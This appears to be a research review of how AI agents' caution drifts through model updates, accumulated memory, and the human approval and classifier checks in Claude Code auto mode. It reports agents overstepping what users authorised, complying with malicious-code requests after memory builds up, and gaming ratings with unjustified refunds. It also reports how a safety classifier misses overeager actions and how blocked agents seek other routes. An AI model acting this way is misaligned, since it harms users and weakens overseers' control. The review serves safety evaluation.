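Confidence can shift even within a short conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) followed three models over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear change. Calibration error rose significantly in two of the three, so calibration can worsen even without a clear change in confidence.

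A threshold can carry over well to new questions when the model and the kind of question stay the same. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on one half of a set of questions to make a model abstain at a chosen rate, then applied them to the other half. On average, the abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target. This result does not show that the error rate among the model's answers stays the same.

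No published test seems to follow an agent's confidence threshold through a change of model version. The closest study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), compares how old and new versions of three language models score the same proposals for machine-learning research. A system that accepts proposals above a certain score has the same problem as an agent with a confidence threshold, because a model update can change the scores while the threshold stays the same.

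The three updates had different effects. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that used to accept the top 10% of proposals would then accept about 17%. For Gemma, the average shift was small and uncertain, but the update replaced 39% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new version of Mistral wrote a specific assessment of each proposal but gave 93% of them one identical score, so no threshold could separate those proposals.

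Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before a new version is deployed. The operator first checks whether the scores still vary. If they have collapsed, the new version should not be used for that task. The operator then checks whether the ranking has changed by more than it does between repeated runs of one version. If it has, the old cases have to be scored again. If only the average has moved, the scores need recalibration. The examples have to come from the deployment's own work, because scores did not collapse after the same Mistral update when the models reviewed computer code.

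This check is still needed when an update raises average accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined cases that got worse after an update even when the model improved overall. The new version's confidence best predicted these regressions on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but other signals did better on harder mathematics and code. A confidence gate could therefore let through new errors on tasks that the agent used to handle well.

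*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models released since GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the reports included a measurement of whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, so operators can't use them to check whether a new version is better or worse calibrated than the old one.

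An operator can check whether a confidence threshold still works by running each new version of the agent on a set of tasks with known outcomes. Suppose 5% of the actions that passed the threshold under the old version were wrong. If 200 actions pass in the test, about 10 should be wrong, give or take 3, so 20 errors would be strong evidence that the threshold no longer works as intended. The operator also has to record how many actions the threshold blocks, in case the new version reports lower confidence and stalls.

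*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that a model provided over the internet may change without a visible version change. An operator using such a model would have to repeat the test regularly, even when the provider has announced no change.

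## Language-model agents whose caution changes with their memory

An agent's caution can also change while its model's weights stay the same. Many language-model agents have a memory, which is text they write during one task and read back before later ones. A model's answer depends on its prompt as well as its weights, so once the prompt includes last month's notes, the same model may act where it used to ask or refuse.

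An agent's memory may contain facts about a user, lessons from earlier tasks, or full records of those tasks, called episodes. Suppose an agent needs a confidence of 0.95 to delete files without asking. It is 0.90 confident about one kind of deletion, so it asks. After a person has approved 20 such deletions, the agent reads the records of these approvals and might be 0.97 confident about the next one. The increase is sensible if the new files are of the same kind, but if they only look similar, the effective threshold has drifted even though nobody changed the set threshold or the model.

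The main experiments on memory measured refusals, unsafe answers and task success rather than stated confidence. Refusal is a cruder check than a confidence threshold, but memory can make an agent refuse less often, which is similar to lowering its threshold.

### A coding agent that refused less often

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for cases where an agent's efforts to improve itself make it less safe, without any outside attack. One agent in the study, which used the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, did three rounds of work on 50 real software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. The team then gave it 160 requests for malicious code from a standard safety test.

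Without its memory, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and complied harmfully with one (0.6%). With the memory in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and complied harmfully with 33 (20.6%). The remaining 25% received intermediate grades, for irrelevant or incomplete code. The memory came from ordinary bug fixing, not harmful tasks. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without questioning whether it applies.

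However, the instructions changed along with the memory. The prompt with memory instructed the agent to use its earlier successes to complete the current task, while the prompt without memory only described it as a helpful coding assistant. That instruction may account for some of the fall in refusals. When the researchers described the memories as reference material and told the agent to decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and harmful compliance fell to 13.1%. Running the original instruction with an empty memory would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the memory.

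The experiment also measured caution only once before and once after, so it can't show whether caution declined steadily or fell mostly because of one particular note.

### Habits that earned good ratings

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful, in which the successes had come from a bad habit. The customer service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the bad habit in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer.

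This control is strong evidence that the memory caused the unsafe answers. But the researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the test does not show how often an agent would build up such a memory by itself.

In one paper, a simulated customer service agent ran for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. In the ten rounds before the drop, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This is a single run, and with ten questions per test, one changed answer moves the result by 10 percentage points. The instructions the paper prints for the simulated rater are about a salesperson who lies about a drone, so they do not explain why the refund was rated highly.

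If caution can collapse this quickly, an operator who tests an agent once a month could find nothing wrong and then miss the problem for weeks. Scheduling tests by how much the agent's memory has changed would be better.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used many more cases but only three rounds for each. Every case started with a mixture of correct and misleading memories, and each round added the agent's own answers to them. In one version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers for six models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o.

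| Type of case | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for advice, answers stored | 84% | 83% |
| Questions asking for advice, answers and biased feedback stored | 84% | 89% |
| Tasks with tools, answers stored | 79% | 87% |

Most of the harm was present in the first round, so it came from the misleading memories the researchers had planted. On advice questions, storing the agent's own answers made no difference on average, but adding biased feedback did. The increase on tasks with tools is harder to interpret, because each round used a different problem and the later ones may have been more difficult.

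Safety instructions and a tool for correcting memories reduced unsafe advice in the third round from 83% to 43%. The reduction was smaller on tasks that involved tools, from 87% to 80%.

A hundred rounds is still short compared with years of use. The much-cited figures for "agent drift" in *Agent Drift* (January 2026) do not fill this gap because they come from a simulation. Such a simulation has to assume how an agent's behaviour changes with each interaction, and that assumption determines the size of the decline. For example, if a simulation cuts an agent's success rate by 0.1% of its current value at each interaction, the rate will be 39% lower after 500 interactions. That calculation cannot show whether real agents decline at this rate, or at all.

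### Notes that get worse with each rewrite

An agent can damage good experiences when it turns them into lessons, so storing only good experiences does not solve the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave 19 visual puzzles to GPT-5.4, which could solve them all without memory. The model then updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles.

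Testing a model on puzzles it has just solved can exaggerate a later fall in accuracy, because some of those successes were lucky. But when the model wrote its notes from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every one, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. Ten further runs used 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least some of the time. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. Results typically varied by about 5 points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall fall.

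The length of the prompt does not explain the decline either. Padding it to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

In another test, coding agents could freely inspect, revise or delete their notes. The table gives their accuracy on puzzles in percent.

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
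| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved at first and then got worse, though Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it had without memory. The true declines are probably somewhat smaller than measured, because they are measured from the highest of several noisy scores, which is partly luck. As with the vision models that trained on their own predictions, a short test would have made the method look helpful.

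Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. With ordinary rewriting, its accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2%. Accuracy was 50.0% when the model could only add notes, and 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them. When it could only add notes and could not see the old ones, accuracy was 70.0%, so earlier mistakes had been distorting later notes. Keeping the original records without summarising them gave 76.6%, so the model was already losing some useful information the first time it summarised an episode.

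A bad note can also make an agent stall. In a simulated web shop, one stored routine made the agent keep clicking through to the next page of results instead of buying anything. Deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate.

These experiments measured skill, but one of the faults they revealed could also affect caution. When a model rewrites a lesson, it may drop the conditions under which the lesson applies. For example, "on the test server, delete old logs without asking" could become "delete old logs without asking".

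Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes and summarising only selectively. This preserves the conditions, but the records grow without limit. It also would not have helped the customer service agent, because an accurate record of a badly judged refund is still a bad example.

### Checking facts before storing them

An agent can also use an uncertainty gate to control what enters its memory. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, designed one to keep out false facts. When the agent extracts a fact from a conversation or document, a language model rates how well the source text supports it, from 0 for contradicted to 1 for fully supported. The model rates each fact five times, and the gate stores the fact only if the average score is at least 0.7. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 average 0.72, so the agent would store that fact.

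Zhang and Li tested the gate on pairs of facts, one true and one with a detail changed, such as the country someone had moved from. If an agent stored everything, half the facts in its memory would therefore be false. The counts in this table follow from the rates they report for the model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Source of the facts | True facts stored | False facts stored | False share of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
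| Long real conversations | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Shorter real conversations about personal details | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |
| Short synthetic texts | 1,000 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |

On real conversations, a similar share of memory was false in both tests, but the gate made different errors. It rejected 42% of the true facts in the long conversations and stored more than half of the false ones in the shorter conversations. The true facts it rejected were mostly implicit or spread over many turns. For example, someone might mention the school run one day and a parents' evening a week later without saying that they have a child. Because the gate requires explicit support, it could reject the correct conclusion that they do.

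Querying the same model more times helped little. On the synthetic texts, going from one query to ten raised the share of stored facts that were true by at most 1 or 2 percentage points. A model tends to repeat its mistakes when asked about the same text again. Changing the model had more effect. With Llama-3.3-70B, the gate stored 34 of the 50 true facts from the long conversations and only 8 of the 50 false ones.

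The trade-off looks worse if most candidate facts are true. Suppose an agent extracts 1,000 facts, of which 900 are true, and the gate performs as it did with Qwen on the long conversations. The agent stores 522 true facts and 30 false ones, which cuts the false share from 10% to about 5%, but it rejects 378 true facts to keep out 70 false ones. The gate is then worthwhile only if storing a false fact does more than about five times as much harm as losing a true one.

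Zhang and Li also describe an optional threshold that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as the memory fills. If the memory has room for 500 facts, a fact scoring 0.65 is accepted until about 312 are stored and rejected afterwards. The threshold is therefore most permissive when the memory is nearly empty, and errors stored then can influence everything that follows. On the synthetic texts, 5.9% of the facts stored using this version were false, compared with 1.2% using the fixed threshold. Zhang and Li recommend this version only where nobody can tune the threshold.

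In the tests on real conversations, the gate looked for supporting evidence in the agent's memory, where the researchers had already placed the true facts. A deployed agent does not start with those facts in memory. If a false fact is stored first, the gate may treat it as support for the next false claim and reject the correction.

### Testing lessons before storing them

A statement can be true and still be a bad lesson for an agent to store. For example, a gate that checks facts against their source would have stored "The customer who got a refund gave a high rating," which was true in the customer service simulation.

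*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) proposes testing what a lesson does before storing it. The agent writes each lesson in four parts: when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how a program can check the outcome. The agent then temporarily applies the lesson to 8 tasks where it should help, 16 that are likely to reveal if it is too broad, and 16 that the agent could already do.

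The agent stores the lesson if it raises the average score on the first set by at least 3 percentage points, fails on at most 5% of the second, and lowers the average on the third by no more than 1 point. If a lesson helps but is too broad, the agent may narrow it once and test it again. One lesson was to edit the existing calendar entry whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". It failed 3 of the 16 tests for broad lessons, for instance when the user wanted a second event. After the agent limited it to requests to change an event's time where exactly one event matched, it failed none, but its benefit fell from 10.4 to 7.6 points.

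In one run, the agent stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that helped enough on their intended tasks but failed other checks, including an average of 23% of the tests for broad lessons. An agent that judged lessons only by whether they helped on similar tasks would have stored these too. About 3.6% of the lessons stored by the full method later proved harmful, compared with 10.6% without the tests for broad lessons.

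The 5% limit is less strict than it sounds. A lesson has to pass all 16 tests, because one failure in 16 is 6.25%. A lesson that fails in 10% of such cases would still pass all of them about 19% of the time, if the tests are independent. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% would take 59 tests without a failure.

The method also needs tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as booking a trip for the right dates. When a language model judged the outcomes instead, the share of harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 9.4%. Many decisions about caution have no automatic check. A program can confirm that an email was sent, but it may not be able to check whether the agent should have asked first.

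### Gates that are too strict or too loose

Tang and colleagues compared their method with stricter and looser ones. A very cautious gate stored few harmful lessons but also improved the agent much less. An agent that stored everything improved at first, but as its memory grew, its success rate levelled off and then fell, while violations kept rising.

A strict gate on memory can stall learning because the agent never uses the lessons it rejects and so gets no feedback on them, just as a lender never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If the gate checks new facts for support in the existing memory, a nearly empty memory also makes them harder to accept. An operator could keep rejected entries in a separate log and audit a random sample, without letting the agent act on the bad ones.

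With a loose gate, an error can lead to new records that seem to support it. Suppose the customer service agent stores the lesson that refunds please customers and then grants ten more. If eight of those customers give high ratings, the memory contains nine favorable records instead of one. The records don't show whether the refunds were justified, so the bad rule looks better supported as the agent gains experience. To correct it, someone has to record whether each refund followed the company's policy, separately from the rating.

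A lesson can also be correct when the agent stores it and become wrong later, for example because the refund policy changes. Tang and colleagues' method therefore keeps checking lessons in use and stops retrieving those that fail too often. Without this monitoring, the share of uses in which a lesson did not have its expected effect rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

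## Human approval and automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user for approval by default before doing either. Whether it asked depended on the type of action, not on the agent's confidence, so the user partly set the threshold for acting by reading each request closely, approving it with little scrutiny, or turning the requests off.

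Users accepted 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully they read the requests. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a careful user and a careless user each accept 93%. The careful user might reject the 10 dangerous requests and another 60 that are harmless but unhelpful. The careless user might reject 70 at random, which on average would stop fewer than one of the dangerous requests.

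Many users also loosened the approval requirement itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. The share of users with any kind of rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The threshold was drifting as individual users changed their settings, although the product's default had not changed.

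### What changed with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

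The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Its caution therefore increases with task difficulty, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

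Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from a change in which users are counted. The data cover only accounts created after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. The old default required manual approval, so some people may also have needed time to find the setting they wanted.

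### Tired of approving, or watching instead

Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many similar ones, would explain the rise in automatic approval but not obviously the rise in interruptions. Anthropic therefore favors the explanation that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets these figures the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that users often cannot keep up when watching an agent in real time.

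Users do seem to pay attention to the agent's general direction. In the August figures, they rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but a sound plan can still lead to a dangerous command.

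The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, where people interrupt more often.

Whether interruptions rise or fall with experience may depend on whether they are counted per turn or per action. In the later study, each message led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ by as much, interruptions would fall from about 1 in 100 actions to 1 in 133, even though they rise from 5% to 9% of turns. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the tool, so the trend per action is unknown.

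Someone watching the agent also has little time to react. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a message triggers about ten actions on average, so they may have around five seconds per action. That is enough time to redirect a clumsy edit, but perhaps not to stop an irreversible deletion.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both explanations in interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of those asked about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents while the agents were working. These self-reports probably make respondents seem more careful than they were, yet only 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

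### Testing people with dangerous requests

To tell whether users have become more selective or less attentive, researchers need to know which actions were dangerous and how many of them users stopped. Both groups would approve more harmless requests, but inattentive users would also miss more of the dangerous ones. The best test would follow the same people for months and randomly insert harmless imitations of dangerous actions into their normal work, both when they approve each step and when they watch the agent work with automatic approval.

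Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands when they approve an agent's actions step by step. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run the command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

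The drop within sessions is consistent with fatigue. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have developed a habit of approving requests in earlier work, not understood the commands, or cared less because the code was not theirs. The experiment also did not measure how well people catch problems when they watch an agent without approving each step.

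People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Each request described the action's effects in plain language, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones.

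Clear requests matter because people can't judge an action they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. Users' automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative requests contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script could contain almost anything.

Reducing the number of approval requests may not make people stricter about those that remain. Some of Yan's participants could set standing rules, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. They told the assistant to ask first in 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. The comparison is not quite fair, because the most cautious participants were never asked about actions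 they had banned outright.

Hospitals have studied a similar problem, alarm fatigue, for much longer. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors were false. Nurses in intensive care had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or turned them off. If one patient's monitors sound 300 alarms a day and 95% are false, a nurse who spends a minute on each alarm takes five hours to find 15 real problems. Nurses have to choose which alarms to answer at that rate, so in hospitals too, a low response rate alone doesn't show whether people are fatigued or using good judgement.

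Still, the harm is well documented. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and several studies linked frequent, unspecific alerts to weaker responses. But longer exposure does not always make fatigue worse. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses and found no significant difference between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though a sample that small could miss a moderate effect.

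*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible mechanisms, overload from having too much to process and desensitization from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Either could explain the decline among Anthropic's testers. Fewer requests would help with overload, but a desensitized reviewer may also need requests that look different when the danger is different.

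### A classifier that replaces most approvals

In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, which its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without a check. For most others, a classifier built on a second language model checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reviews only those.

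Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Version | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass cuts false blocks by a factor of about 20 but lets through more overeager actions. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

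Few people seem to be in the careful group. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 checked actions a day and one in 10,000 is overeager. At the rates in the table, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten overeager actions each day, let one or two through, and wrongly block about 400 ordinary actions.

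A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would read about 408 instead of 100,000, and 1 in 50 would be overeager instead of 1 in 10,000. That should make each request more worth reading, but the reviewer could still make bad decisions. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.

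### Trying a safer route after a block

If every block ended the session, false blocks alone would end it after an average of 1/0.004 = 250 checked actions. Anthropic avoids this by telling the agent that the action was blocked and letting it look for a safer way to do the task, so a false block usually leads to one extra attempt rather than a stall. For example, an agent blocked from deleting a whole folder might remove only the files it created.

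In the original design, the agent stopped and turned to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. With false blocks at 0.4%, the twentieth comes after an average of

20/0.004 = 5,000

checked actions. If the blocks are independent, about two thirds of sessions would reach that point between roughly 3,900 and 6,100 actions. A typical interactive session has about four turns of ten actions, so the limit of 20 matters mainly for agents that run for a long time.

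How often an agent reaches the limit of three blocks in a row depends more on whether it can find a different route than on small changes in the 0.4% false-block rate. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million actions. But a blocked agent often tries something similar, and the classifier may block it again for the same reason. If each new attempt has a 50% chance of being blocked, the agent reaches the limit about once in 1,000 actions. At 10%, it does so about once in 25,000.

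Anthropic later relaxed the rule. According to *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode now pauses at either limit and asks the user about the blocked action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes, and the count of 20 restarts once auto mode has reached that limit. The figure of 5,000 is now the average interval between pauses, not the length of a session. A pause can still become a long stall if nobody answers, as happened to the Waymo robotaxis waiting for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout.

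Unattended runs have changed more. In March, the program ended a run that reached either limit. Now it blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. An overnight job can therefore continue after a series of false blocks, but an agent that keeps attempting harmful actions also no longer stops at either limit.

Users can see recently blocked actions and retry them with manual approval, so they can find and report false blocks. There is no such list of actions that the classifier approved but should have blocked, so an operator who adjusted it using only these reports, without auditing approved actions, would gradually make it too permissive.

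### Automatic approval becomes the default

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026. From 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen a different default kept their setting unless they agreed to switch. Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through the API still had to turn auto mode on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans.

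By August, the acceptance rate for manual approval requests had reached 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. It also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

That difference is encouraging but does not show how much harm auto mode prevented. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks or habits. A language model graded the harm, and the comparison includes only flagged sessions. If blocked attempts also caused sessions to be flagged, they would add harmless sessions to auto mode's total and make its harm rate look lower. A trial that assigned modes at random and counted harm in all sessions would give a clearer answer.

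At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block, even if the agent never attempts anything dangerous. To show that the classifier is useful, someone would have to check how many of the blocks were justified.

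Working with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic has since reduced the classifier's miss rate on deliberately difficult synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 17% miss rate for real overeager actions, because the tests were different. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

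The new default also changes what the usage figures mean. Before August, users who moved to automatic approval had chosen it, out of trust or fatigue. Many new users now start with automatic approval and may never have read a series of approval requests. A repeat of the February study would need to separate people who left the default alone from those who considered the options and kept it.
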